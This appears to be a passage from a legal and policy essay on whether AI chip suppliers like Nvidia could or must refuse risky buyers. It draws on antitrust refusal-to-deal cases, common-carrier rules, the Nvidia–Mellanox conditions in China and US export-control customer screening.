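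The third element protects competitors, but most of Nvidia's buyers are only customers. A university that wants accelerators for medical research does not compete with Nvidia. AMD competes with Nvidia but has no use for its finished chips, though it might want access to the software and the connections that make them work together. Compute providers have a better claim because Nvidia also sells cloud services, and an AI developer could point out that Nvidia releases its own AI models. The Malaysian company could therefore argue that, like the towns in *Otter Tail*, it is both a buyer and a rival.

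A customer that is not a rival may also be the wrong plaintiff. In *Trinko*, three justices would have dismissed a law firm's case against Verizon on this ground, without examining Verizon's conduct. According to Mondaq's summary of Justice Stevens's opinion, the firm's injury was derivative because any harm fell first on the telephone company that sold it service, and that company was the proper plaintiff.

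The fourth element raises a difficulty absent from the older cases. A bridge can usually carry one more train, but during a chip shortage, a judge who ordered Nvidia to sell a rack to a buyer in Malaysia would be deciding who goes without. Nvidia could also offer a legitimate reason for refusing if American law prohibited the export or if it had good evidence that the buyer was a front.

The claim would probably fail, and a similar claim by a university would almost certainly fail. American law thus leaves a supplier acting alone largely free to refuse buyers, at least when refusing gives it no advantage over a rival.

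A monopolist has less freedom to attach conditions to a sale than to refuse one outright. In a 2008 report that it withdrew a year later, the U.S. Department of Justice distinguished flat refusals to deal with rivals from refusals that depend on a condition, such as buying a second product. It thought courts should examine the condition's effect on competition. If Nvidia sold only to developers who tested their models, that would not obviously harm any competitor. But if the tests had to run on Nvidia's own software, the condition would look like tying, which means forcing customers to take one product in order to get another.

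### The European cases

European Union law places a special responsibility on dominant companies not to distort competition, and its courts have ordered sharing more readily than American ones. In *Magill* (1995), three broadcasters each published a weekly guide to their own programmes and refused to let an Irish publisher, Magill, combine the listings in one magazine. The European Court of Justice ruled that exceptional circumstances made the refusal abusive. Only the broadcasters had the listings, viewers wanted a combined guide that nobody sold, and the broadcasters, by refusing, kept the market for weekly guides to themselves without justification.

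The court set a stricter test in *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner, who published a small Austrian daily newspaper, wanted a much larger publisher to deliver his paper through its national home-delivery network. The court said he would have to show that the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from him, that it had no objective justification, and that the network was indispensable. He could use the post, shops and kiosks, even if they were less convenient. He would also have had to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for a newspaper with the larger publisher's circulation, not just that his own paper was too small to pay for one.

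In *Microsoft* (2007), the EU's lower court upheld a European Commission order requiring Microsoft to give makers of rival server software the technical information they needed to work with Windows. Some rivals had survived without it, but the court held that the Commission could act before they left the market, because the refusal only had to be likely to eliminate all *effective* competition. The court also broadened *Magill*'s requirement that a refusal block a new product, so that holding back technical development could count as harm to consumers.

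A case that Google lost in February 2025 made it even easier to challenge a refusal of access to some platforms. The energy company Enel X had built an app for finding and booking charging stations for electric cars, and Google refused to make it work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's dashboard. The Court of Justice ruled that Android Auto did not have to be indispensable to the app, which still worked on phones. The *Bronner* requirement of indispensability applies to infrastructure that a company built for its own business, whereas Google had designed Android Auto for other companies' apps as well. Refusing access to such a platform can be abusive if access would make an app more attractive to consumers.

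The court also said that Google could refuse access if granting it would endanger the security or integrity of the platform, or would be technically impossible. Google had argued that it had no template (a ready-made design for a type of app) for charging apps, but the court held that this alone did not justify a refusal. Google would have to develop a template within a reasonable time, and could charge an appropriate price for the work.

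The Malaysian company's case would be almost as weak under *Bronner* as under *MCI*, because the test is what a business as large as the dominant one could build, and Google has built its own accelerators. *Microsoft* would be more useful to a rival chip designer that wanted technical information about Nvidia's systems. The Android Auto ruling might apply to CUDA, Nvidia's software environment, which thousands of outside developers use. Whether it would apply to an ordinary sale of chips is less clear, since the buyer is not asking to connect to anything that Nvidia runs.

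European law gives more protection than American law to companies that are only customers of a dominant supplier. The 1978 judgment that defined dominance concerned United Brands, a banana importer that stopped supplying a Danish distributor after the distributor promoted a competitor's fruit. The court held that a dominant company may not cut off a long-standing customer who follows normal commercial practice and places ordinary orders. A compute provider that had bought from Nvidia for years could rely on that rule if Nvidia suddenly stopped selling to it, but a new company whose first order is for 7,200 accelerators could not.

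### A duty to supply and a duty to refuse

Essential-facilities law therefore fits poorly with gatekeeper duties. The doctrine can require a monopolist to supply a rival, while a safety duty may require it to refuse a buyer. The doctrine protects competition, and its tests do not cover the harm that a diverted chip or a dangerous model might do to people. If a court declared accelerators an essential facility, the ruling would give Nvidia no reason to ask what its customers do with them.

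Safety duties and essential-facilities law also conflict most where refusal would be most effective. A refusal would stop the Malaysian company if it could get accelerators only from Nvidia, but a court would then also have its best reason to order the sale. If the company could buy from AMD the following week, Nvidia would be free to refuse, but its refusal would prevent very little. Evidence that a supplier is a chokepoint therefore strengthens both the case for a safety duty and the legal case against leaving refusals to the supplier's judgement.

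Only some duties create this conflict. A reporting duty does not, because it denies nobody a chip. Customer screening does so only when it ends in a refusal or takes so long that it amounts to one. Conditional access is a direct exception to any duty to supply, just as it would be to a common carrier's duty to serve everyone.

Lawmakers could still borrow some of the doctrine's rules for a supplier that must refuse some buyers. The order in *Terminal Railroad* required nearly equal terms for owners and outsiders. For accelerators, a similar rule would require Nvidia to apply the same checks to its own cloud service, and to compute providers in which it owns shares, as to unrelated buyers. If Nvidia rejected the Malaysian company for not identifying its tenants and then sold the racks to an affiliate that also hadn't, the stated reason would be an obvious pretext. The same checks could still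 lead to different decisions, because a buyer with hidden owners is riskier than one with a public share register.

The Android Auto judgment also offers a model for refusing access. Google needed a reason that others could test, and it could not keep refusing simply because it had not prepared. A chip supplier could likewise be required to tell a rejected buyer what was missing, and to decide within a set time once the buyer had supplied it. The supplier could charge a reasonable fee for an unusually expensive check. These rules would not settle what makes a buyer dangerous, but they would make it harder for a supplier to disguise a commercial preference as caution.

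### Can a supplier refuse on safety grounds without a law?

If Nvidia decided by itself to refuse chips to a developer it considered too careless, the nearest European precedent, *Hilti* (1991), would weigh against it. Hilti made nail guns for construction, the cartridges that fire them and the nails. It made its cartridges hard to get for customers who wanted to use other companies' nails, and argued in its defence that those nails were unsafe. The EU's lower court upheld a fine of 6 million ecus, the forerunner of the euro. The court noted that British law already punished the sale of dangerous products and that British authorities could enforce it, but Hilti had not asked them to act. It said that a dominant company's role did not include removing products from the market on its own initiative because it considered them dangerous, whether or not it was right.

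Nvidia could distinguish its position from Hilti's, because Hilti sold more nails by keeping out its rivals' nails, whereas a supplier that refuses a careless developer loses revenue for no obvious gain. That defence would be much weaker if the developer competed with Nvidia's own models or did half its training on Google's TPUs. In Europe, a judge could still follow *Hilti* and tell Nvidia to take its concerns to the officials who enforce the EU's AI Act, which already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In a country with no such law, Nvidia could reply that there was no authority to take them to.

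The security defence in the Android Auto case would not fill the gap, because it concerns damage to the platform itself, such as an app that distracts the driver by interfering with the dashboard. A developer could train a dangerous model on Nvidia's chips without harming the chips or CUDA.

American courts are also suspicious of private safety rules, but the leading case concerned an agreement between competitors. The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy design and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 without deciding whether the danger was real. The court said that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and that an industry that thinks it is an exception has to persuade Congress.

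The engineers' case would not prevent Nvidia from refusing a buyer on its own, because the Colgate rule covers refusals by a single company. It would matter if suppliers agreed to honour a shared blacklist, which they might do to stop rejected diverters from trying the next seller. That would be an agreement among competitors not to sell to certain customers. In 1941 the Supreme Court condemned such an agreement among dress designers, who had refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The designers argued that the copying was itself unlawful, but the court held that this would not have justified their boycott.

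Voluntary screening in the United States is therefore legally safest when each supplier does it alone, but that also makes it easiest for rejected buyers to evade. Suppliers could avoid part of the problem by reporting refused orders to a public authority, which could then warn other suppliers. The authority could also issue binding instructions, but it would need a law to do so.

### What a statute changes

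Regulating an industry does not by itself exempt it from antitrust law. Otter Tail claimed an exemption because the Federal Power Act already governed its dealings with other electricity systems. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the act left those dealings largely to the companies' own commercial decisions and nobody had ordered Otter Tail to refuse to deal with the towns.

*Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) shows how a stronger regulatory system can displace antitrust claims. Investors accused ten investment banks of exploiting demand for newly issued shares. The banks had allegedly sold them only to buyers who promised to buy more later at higher prices, or who paid inflated commissions. The Supreme Court dismissed the antitrust suit because it was clearly incompatible with securities law. The court relied on four points:

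- The activity lay at the heart of what securities law regulates.
- A regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, had legal authority over it.
- The regulator was actively using that authority.
- Antitrust courts might impose requirements that conflicted with the regulator's.

The court was especially worried about the last of these. Only a fine line separates lawful from unlawful ways of selling new shares, and different juries might draw it in different places. Banks that feared triple damages would then avoid conduct that the regulator wanted to allow.

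Accelerator suppliers would have the same worry. Suppose an American statute banned sales to any buyer without a safety certificate from a federal agency. If the Malaysian company lacked one, Nvidia could refuse it with little fear of an antitrust suit. If Nvidia refused a certified company out of extra caution, the refusal would be its own choice and the ordinary antitrust rules would apply. A vaguer statute that required suppliers to take "reasonable steps" to avoid dangerous customers would be a harder case, because it would leave room for both honest caution and favouritism. The supplier's protection might then depend on whether the agency had issued detailed guidance and was enforcing it.

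Congress can settle much of this in the statute's text. The Telecommunications Act contained a clause that preserved antitrust law, so the Court in *Trinko* could not treat the act as an exemption. It held that the clause preserved existing antitrust claims but created no new ones. It still counted the regulator's presence against the plaintiff, a law firm, because a court can add less when an agency can already order access and punish delays. A chip statute could include a similar clause and protect only refusals that the agency requires, which would leave Nvidia open to suits over refusals it chose on its own.

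The EU has a comparable rule. The Court of Justice held in *Ladbroke* (1997) that the competition rules do not apply to conduct that national law requires of a company, but do apply to conduct that the law merely encourages. The rule developed in cases about the laws of EU member states, so its protection would be less certain for a company that refused a European buyer to comply with an American statute. A regulator in another country could also treat that compliance as an offence.

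### Nvidia, Mellanox and two governments

Nvidia is already in that position in China. In April 2020 China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) approved Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment lets thousands of processors work together. SAMR estimated that Nvidia had 90–95% of the world market for GPU accelerators and 95–100% of the Chinese one, and that Mellanox had 80–85% of the Chinese market for one type of networking equipment, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020). SAMR feared that the merged company would use its power over one product to force customers to buy the other.

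SAMR therefore attached seven conditions, two of them secret. Nvidia had to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms and keep its products compatible with those of competitors. It also could not give worse service, prices or software functions to customers who bought the chips and the networking equipment separately, according to Ni's article *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查* in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. These are the remedies of essential-facilities law, but SAMR imposed them as conditions for approving a merger and did not have to prove that anyone had unlawfully refused to supply.

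One condition, new to Chinese merger control, required that customers be able to stockpile the products for up to a year. Akin Gump suspected that SAMR wanted to protect Chinese buyers in case the United States tightened its export rules. ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified to Congress that a redacted condition kept Mellanox's engineering operations in Israel. He believed that here, too, Chinese officials feared losing access to the technology, in this case if the work moved to the United States. He added that Nvidia had planned to leave it in Israel anyway.

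In August 2022 the United States began to require licences for exports of Nvidia's best accelerators to China. Nvidia designed weaker versions, and the government restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, and in April 2025 the government began to require a licence for that as well.

SAMR opened an investigation in December 2024. On 15 September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both China's antitrust law and the 2020 conditions. PBS reported that the statement was one sentence long and mentioned no penalty. The fullest public account of SAMR's reasoning comes from Nvidia, which told investors in August 2026 that SAMR objected to its compliance with American export controls, which required it to offer degraded products in China. By Nvidia's account, SAMR considered this unfair discrimination against Chinese customers.

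On that reasoning, Nvidia had no realistic way to obey both governments. Selling the H100 in China without a licence would have broken American law, and selling the H20 instead broke the Chinese conditions. Leaving the market would have broken its promise to keep supplying it. Nvidia could have treated everyone equally only by selling the weaker chip worldwide, which would have ruined its business.

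SAMR may have had other motives. Calcalist's *China rules Nvidia violated antitrust law in Mellanox case* notes that the finding came as China and the United States were negotiating over access to advanced chips, and Fortune (2025) reported that many observers took it as a signal to Washington. China's own conduct also fits badly with the complaint, since its government was part of the reason Chinese customers lacked good Nvidia chips. The United States started to license some H20 sales in August 2025, but the Chinese government restricted the purchases. It did the same with the H200, a much stronger chip, after the first American licences in February 2026. Nvidia has shipped only a fraction of the H200s it has permission to sell, and they brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

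The case is still open. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* announced in November 2025 that China would end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies. But Nvidia listed the case as a risk nine months later, and SAMR had not published final findings by early December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*. Nvidia has been able to apply since April 2026 to have the 2020 conditions removed, but they remain binding until SAMR lifts them.

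AMD could face a similar conflict. SAMR's conditions on AMD's purchase of the chip designer Xilinx included offering Chinese customers prices no less favourable than before the merger, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2022). An American safety law covering every large supplier would therefore apply to at least two companies with supply commitments in China.

Such a law might be easier to reconcile with those commitments than export controls are, provided it set the same conditions for buyers everywhere. A Chinese developer that met the conditions could buy the same chips as an American developer, so SAMR would have less reason to call the law discriminatory. The conflict would return if a buyer could qualify only by doing something its own government prohibited, such as letting American inspectors into its data centre.

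## Common-carrier rules: serving everyone, with lawful exceptions

A common carrier is a business, typically a railway or telephone company, that must by law serve everyone on just, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Essential-facilities law mainly helps a monopolist's rivals, but common-carrier law protects ordinary customers too. Courts and regulators have been working out for well over a century when a carrier may refuse a customer. A chip supplier that had to sell to almost everyone but refuse a few would face the same problem.

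### Who counts as a common carrier

The usual American tests for common carriers come from two 1976 cases that NARUC, the association of state utility regulators, brought against the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the first, *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission*, in January. It concerned companies that planned to run two-way radio systems for paying clients, like those taxi firms use to direct drivers. The FCC did not want to regulate these companies as common carriers, and the court agreed that they probably weren't.

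A common carrier, the court explained, "undertakes to carry for all people indifferently". A company can be a common carrier even if its service is useful to only a small part of the public, and it can turn away business that it does not normally handle or lacks the capacity for. But a company that decides case by case whom to serve, and on what terms, is not a common carrier. The radio companies would probably sign fairly long contracts with a stable group of clients and choose new ones by how well they suited the system.

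A month later, in *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Com'rs v. F.C.C.* (1976), the D.C. Circuit considered two-way communication over cable television networks. It added a second test, that customers must be able to send messages of their own choosing. It also judged each activity separately, so a cable company could be a common carrier for its two-way channels even if it was not one for its television programmes.

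Market share is not part of either test. According to the radio decision, courts first accepted price and service regulation of railways partly because the railways were near-monopolies. But Congress later put similar rules on competitive industries, such as trucking in 1935. Dominance can be a good reason to impose a duty to serve, but it does not make a company a common carrier.

Nvidia's data-centre business would fail the first test. Large buyers negotiate with it over quantities, prices and delivery dates, and in a shortage it chooses which orders to fill first. In their 2023 policy brief *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania cite reports that it favours some customers. A duty to serve would prohibit this favouritism, but the favouritism also keeps Nvidia outside the definition of a common carrier. A compute provider that rents accelerators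 by the hour, at posted prices, to anyone with a credit card comes much closer to meeting the definition. Nvidia might pass the second test, since buyers decide what to compute, but a rule about carrying messages is an awkward fit for processors.

In the radio decision, the court first asked whether any law compelled the companies to serve everyone, and then looked at how they would behave. Congress could therefore impose this duty on chip suppliers even though their current practice does not create it. It would not have to copy every telephone rule. Reid (2024), writing about internet platforms, recommends deciding who is a common carrier separately from which rules to impose. For example, a chip law could require equal treatment without setting prices.

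### What the Communications Act requires

Under section 201 of the Communications Act, a carrier must provide service "upon reasonable request", and its charges and practices must be just and reasonable. Section 202 prohibits unreasonable discrimination between customers who want a similar service. The act allows reasonable differences and mentions separate rates for day, night, press and government messages. A similar rule for chips could permit a bulk discount that reflects lower costs, but not a special price for a compute provider in which Nvidia owns shares.

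The statute sets the penalty for knowing discrimination at $6,000 per offence, plus $300 for each day it continues. Huang's price for one B200 was at least five times the per-offence penalty, so a chip law would need much larger fines.

Under section 214, a carrier generally needs the FCC's permission to build a new line or to withdraw service from a community. The FCC can attach conditions to its approval, and it can also order a carrier to add facilities. Ordering Nvidia to expand would do little to increase the supply of chips, because Nvidia depends on TSMC's factories and other companies' memory. The licensing power has been more useful for security. In 2021 the FCC revoked the authorisation of China Telecom's American subsidiary over fears that the Chinese government could exploit the company.

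### Equal service while chips are scarce

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest applying part of this tradition to hardware by requiring chip designers and fabricators to serve customers equally, at least until fabrication capacity becomes more available. They are worried about competition, because a supplier with its own cloud service or AI models could deny chips to rivals, and one without them could still favor some customers over others. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025, Sitaraman repeated the general argument in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, saying that small businesses should not pay more for infrastructure or be shut out of it.

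The proposal for chips is a single sentence in a long article, and it does not define "equally" for cases where orders exceed supply. Suppose Nvidia can deliver 100,000 accelerators in a quarter. A large cloud company orders 150,000, the Malaysian compute provider from the earlier example orders its 7,200, and other buyers order 42,800, bringing the total to 200,000. If Nvidia fills orders first come, first served, the cloud company can take the entire supply by ordering a day before the others.

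If Nvidia instead gives every buyer half of what it asked for, the Malaysian company gets 3,600 accelerators and the cloud company 75,000. But buyers can then get more by exaggerating their orders. If the cloud company orders 300,000, total orders rise to 350,000 and each buyer gets about 29% of its request. The cloud company then receives roughly 86,000 accelerators, leaving the Malaysian company with about 2,060. A regulator could discourage inflated orders by requiring large deposits, though small buyers would find those hardest to pay.

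Narechania and Sitaraman point out that equal access means little if a company can quote an unwelcome customer a prohibitive price, which is why carriers traditionally had to publish their rates and stick to them. During a shortage, however, sellers also use high prices to decide who goes without. A regulator that held prices down would need another way to allocate the supply.

They also admit that equal-treatment rules are hard to police, and they prefer structural separation, which bars a company from a line of business. To police equal treatment, a regulator has to audit the company or wait for complaints, and customers may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. Congress imposed separation on the railways in 1906, when it stopped them from carrying most goods they had an interest in. Separation would remove Nvidia's reason to favour its own cloud service, but Nvidia could still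 favour one outside customer over another.

### Lawful reasons to refuse

American common-carrier law has never required carriers to accept everyone. This matters for Nvidia because an equal-service rule would be dangerous if it forced the company to sell to a front company. *Deplatforming*, Sitaraman's 2023 history of exclusion from essential services, describes how nineteenth-century innkeepers had to take all comers but could refuse thieves and belligerents. Later rules in transport, communications, energy and banking allowed companies to exclude customers who did not pay, who would overload the service, or who threatened other users, society or national security. The same history includes exclusions by race and for offending public morality, so precedent alone does not justify a ground for refusal.

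The cable rules behind the second NARUC case required operators to offer some channels to paying users on a first-come, non-discriminatory basis, but also to prohibit gambling and obscenity. Operators had to publish their rates and keep a public record of everyone who had asked for channel time. A chip supplier could keep a similar record for the regulator, who could use it to check whether the supplier rejected small buyers for faults it overlooked in large ones.

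A duty to serve could make Nvidia screen buyers more honestly. In a shortage, Nvidia loses almost nothing by refusing an unfamiliar buyer and does not have to explain why. If it had to serve everyone who met the rules, it would need a reason for each refusal, and a regulator could check that reason. Narechania and Sitaraman evidently consider the duties to serve and to screen compatible. Their 2023 brief proposes equal service for chips and also suggests licensing rules that would require cloud companies to know their customers, as banks do.

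A supplier can also serve buyers equally while applying the same conditions to all of them. Sitaraman found that nineteenth-century carriers had terms of service and still had a duty to serve. A rule requiring every buyer of more than a certain number of accelerators to test its models would formally treat those buyers alike. It could still burden small companies more, since a test costs about the same regardless of the developer's size.

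### Cutting off a gambling line

In 1961 Congress tried to deprive illegal bookmakers of their telephones. The rule is section 1084(d) of the criminal title of the U.S. Code (2011), and an updated copy of the U.S. Code from July 2026 has the same wording. It works in four steps:

1. A federal, state or local law-enforcement agency notifies the carrier in writing that someone is using, or will use, a line to send or receive gambling information illegally.
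2. The carrier gives the customer reasonable notice.
3. The carrier cuts off the line, and nobody can win damages from it for obeying.
4. The customer can ask a court or regulator to keep the line open or restore it.

Telephone News System, a Chicago company, had played recorded horse-racing information to callers since 1956. On 25 April 1962 the Justice Department wrote to Illinois Bell that Telephone News System's lines were being used for illegal gambling, and suggested giving five days' notice before disconnecting them. Two days later Illinois Bell told the company that it would cut off service on 5 May. The company sued on 4 May, and a judge ordered the line kept open while the case continued.

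The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Telephone News System, Inc. v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co* (1963) required the telephone company and the government to show that the customer had probably broken the law, even though the customer had brought the lawsuit. They succeeded, and a three-judge panel upheld section 1084(d) nearly sixteen months after the Justice Department's letter. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Telephone News System, Inc. v. Illinois Bell Telephone* (1964) affirmed the judgment in one sentence.

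Judge Hubert Will, one of the three judges in *Telephone News System*, concurred only reluctantly. He complained that the company did not learn what it was accused of until after it sued. The government had alleged a violation of federal law but proved only a violation of Illinois law, mostly with testimony it gathered after the lawsuit began. A criminal court could have fined the company at most $500 for a first offence, whereas losing its telephones would put it out of business. Will also worried that officials would start using the same shortcut for tax or securities offences, and with other utilities.

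His concern about procedure was reasonable, as a case under a separate California rule shows. On 13 August 1963, the Los Angeles police chief wrote to a telephone company about a number allegedly used for bookmaking (California Public Utilities Commission, 1964). Ten days later, the company disconnected the subscriber, Michael Aiello. He had no telephone for ten months, until the company reconnected him the day before his hearing. The company's lawyer blamed the delay on a filing that Aiello had not made.

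The gambling rule leaves the carrier with very little to investigate. The police make an accusation and the carrier acts on it. Because the carrier faces no legal risk for complying, it has no reason to question a weak accusation. A similar rule would work for a chip supplier if officials already knew that the Malaysian company was a front, but it would not help them find out.

### Keeping robocalls off the network

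The FCC's rules on illegal robocalls require carriers to do more of the investigating. An automated scam call may pass through several telephone companies before reaching the victim, and each usually knows only the company that handed it the call. Chip suppliers that sell through server makers and distributors have much the same problem.

Telephone companies could not simply block calls they disliked, because the FCC had long treated most blocking as an unreasonable practice under sections 201 and 202. In 2017 it began to allow them to block certain calls that were very likely to be illegal. Since then it has built a system with five main parts:

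1. **Know who is upstream.** Each provider must take reasonable steps to make sure that the companies sending it calls are not using its network for large amounts of illegal traffic. The FCC leaves the exact steps to the provider.
2. **File in a public database.** Providers must describe how they prevent illegal robocalls and certify that the information is true.
3. **Refuse unlisted companies.** Since September 2021, providers have had to reject calls that come directly from a telephone company missing from the database.
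4. **Help trace calls.** An industry group follows a suspicious call back one company at a time, and each must answer within 24 hours.
5. **Remove offenders.** The FCC tells a company what is wrong and usually gives it 10 or 14 days to fix the problem or defend itself. If it does neither, the FCC removes it, and other providers have two business days to stop taking its calls. A removed company needs the FCC's permission to return.

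Even then, providers must not block emergency calls to 911.

The FCC first removed a company, Global UC, in November 2022. In December 2024 it warned 2,411 providers that their filings were deficient, and in August 2025 it removed 185 companies and then more than 1,200 others. Most of the companies removed that August had failed to correct their paperwork. That failure is much easier to prove than a role in fraud, but it is also easier for a competent fraudster to avoid.

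There is little sign that the system has reduced the total number of robocalls. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received 50.5 billion in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024, though its count includes legal calls such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half over roughly the same period. People may have received fewer scam calls or stopped bothering to complain. Both sets of figures predate the 2025 mass removals, and neither separates the database's effect from that of call-blocking apps and prosecutions.

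Removal also affects people who did nothing wrong. A small telephone company may carry calls for a dentist's office as well as for scammers. If Nvidia refused to supply the Malaysian company because of one suspicious tenant, all the other tenants would lose computing power too. It would often be better to let the company drop that tenant first.

### The objection that chips are goods

A critic could object that these rules all concern services, whereas an accelerator is a product that the supplier sells once. A telephone company can connect a customer it has doubts about and disconnect it later, but Nvidia cannot take back 7,200 accelerators once the Malaysian company has them.

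The objection is strong against copying the gambling rule, which depends on being able to cut a customer off, but weaker against copying the robocall rules. A supplier could refuse all new orders from a buyer that a public authority had removed from a list, although the buyer would keep the chips it already had.

It does not rule out equal treatment at the time of sale either. The Robinson-Patman Act, an American law passed in 1936, can prohibit a seller from charging competing buyers different prices for the same product if competition would suffer, unless the difference reflects costs or the seller is meeting a rival's price. The act covers only goods sold for use or resale within the United States, and it explicitly leaves sellers free to choose their customers. An equal-service law for chips would have to take away some of that freedom, which would be a bigger change for a seller of goods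 than for a telephone company.

### Notice and appeal for a refused buyer

Because a sale is hard to reverse, a chip rule would have to settle most disputes before delivery. Telephone News System could keep its line while it argued in court, but a chip buyer would have no chips during the dispute, so every week of delay would work like a refusal. Delays are especially harmful in a fast-growing industry. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would increase about 2.7-fold in the ten months that Aiello waited for his telephone. The same chips would then give a buyer only 37% of the share of world capacity they would have given at the start.

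A better procedure would divide the work between Nvidia and a public authority. Nvidia knows its order book and can spot an implausible purchase, so it could pause the Malaysian order and report it to the authority. It would also tell the buyer what was wrong, for example that nobody could identify the owner of a 40% stake. The authority would then have a fixed period, perhaps three weeks, to approve or prohibit the sale. Meanwhile, Nvidia would hold the buyer's place in the queue, so that the delay wouldn't make an honest buyer lose a year's allocation.

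The authority, not Nvidia, should have to defend a prohibition when it is appealed. It has access to intelligence that a supplier lacks and no commercial interest in who gets the chips. Some of its evidence may be secret, but it could show a judge everything and give the buyer a summary. That would answer at least part of Judge Will's complaint.

The hardest choice is what happens if the authority misses its deadline. If the sale goes ahead automatically, a diverter could get the chips permanently because the office was overworked. If the order stays frozen, the office can refuse any buyer by doing nothing. One compromise would be to release smaller orders at the deadline and allow a single extension for very large ones, since a mistake about 72 accelerators matters much less than one about 7,200.

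### Why a clear statute is probably necessary

An American agency that tried to create this system by declaring chip suppliers to be common carriers would risk losing in court. In the 1976 radio decision, the court said that common-carrier status depends on what a company does, so the FCC could not grant or withhold it to suit its regulatory goals. Three years later, the Supreme Court struck down the FCC's rules on public access to cable channels because they effectively turned cable operators into common carriers without permission from Congress.

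Broadband is the most recent example. The FCC decided in 2015 that internet providers were common carriers, then reversed itself in 2017 and again in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, struck down the 2024 order. It ruled that broadband is an "information service" under the Communications Act, which allows common-carrier regulation only of telecommunications services. The court did not have to defer to the FCC because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2024 that judges must decide for themselves the best reading of an ambiguous statute.

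The ruling interpreted definitions that do not apply to chips, so it does not directly prevent another agency from acting under another law. But if the FCC could not impose these duties on companies whose business is carrying messages, an agency that tried to impose them on a manufacturer under a vague power would probably have a weaker case. The telephone exceptions have a firmer legal basis because Congress wrote the gambling rule itself and, in a 2019 law, told the FCC to require several of the measures against robocalls.

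The closest existing power over chip sales is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them first. The president could use the Act to put the Pentagon first in Nvidia's queue, but it was not designed to give a university and a cloud company equal priority.

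## Customer screening as export controls already require it

American export controls already make chip sellers screen their customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls through the Export Administration Regulations, which mainly cover civilian goods with military uses. Before shipping an AI chip abroad, a seller must find out whether it needs a government licence. That depends on the chip, the country, the buyer and the use.

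These duties apply to anyone who exports a controlled chip or passes it on abroad. A distributor selling one server has the same obligations as Nvidia, because the law bases them on the product's danger rather than the seller's market share.

### When an order needs a licence

The Malaysian compute provider in the earlier example wants 100 NVL72 racks. The chips in these racks are well above the performance limits in the regulations, so the seller has to look at the country, the buyer and the use.

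BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced accelerators going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, while the public could still comment on it. Before then, a shipment did not need a licence merely because it was going to Malaysia. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting requirements. The Malaysian company has neither an American headquarters nor an American ultimate parent, so its order needs a licence.

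The seller would have had to investigate the company's ownership even without that rule. An order for delivery anywhere outside the United States needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Suppose a local businessman owns 60% of the Malaysian company and a Singapore holding company with unclear owners has the other 40%. The Malaysian company has no Chinese parent on paper, but the November rule also requires exporters to look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, so Nvidia cannot stop once it has identified the majority owner.

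The seller also checks everyone involved in the deal against the government's lists of restricted parties, the best known of which is the Entity List. Officials from several departments can add a company to that list if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that it has acted against American security or foreign-policy interests (BIS, 2023).

A restricted company can try to buy through an affiliate. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties in total, so two listed parties with stakes of 30% and 20% would have been enough. BIS suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a trade deal with China. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) gives 9 November 2026 as the end of the suspension, unless BIS extended it. During the suspension, the restrictions applied only to the listed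 companies and addresses, according to the law firm Fenwick. The 40% stake in the Malaysian company would be too small to trigger the rule on its own, even if a listed company turned out to hold it.

Finally, some uses require a licence wherever the buyer is, including weapons of mass destruction and certain military intelligence work. The November rule added data centres that give companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies remote access to a large amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A B200 scores roughly 36,000 to 40,000, so about 300 to 330 of them reach the limit. A Chinese tenant that rented five of the Malaysian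 company's 100 racks would exceed it.

### What counts as knowing

The rules on use depend on what the seller knows, and the regulations define knowledge broadly. The definition, as quoted by the law firm MassPoint, includes both certainty and "awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

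Even this broad definition would miss many cases in which a check is worthwhile. In the earlier model of a chip sale, a check benefited society once the chance of diversion passed about 1.3%. That is well below a high probability, so a seller that investigated only when it "knew" of a problem would investigate far too rarely.

BIS therefore also tells sellers which warning signs, or red flags, should make them ask questions. The red flags in its general "Know Your Customer" guidance, which dates from 1996, include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a buyer offering cash for very expensive equipment, a buyer declining routine installation, and a freight company named as the final destination.

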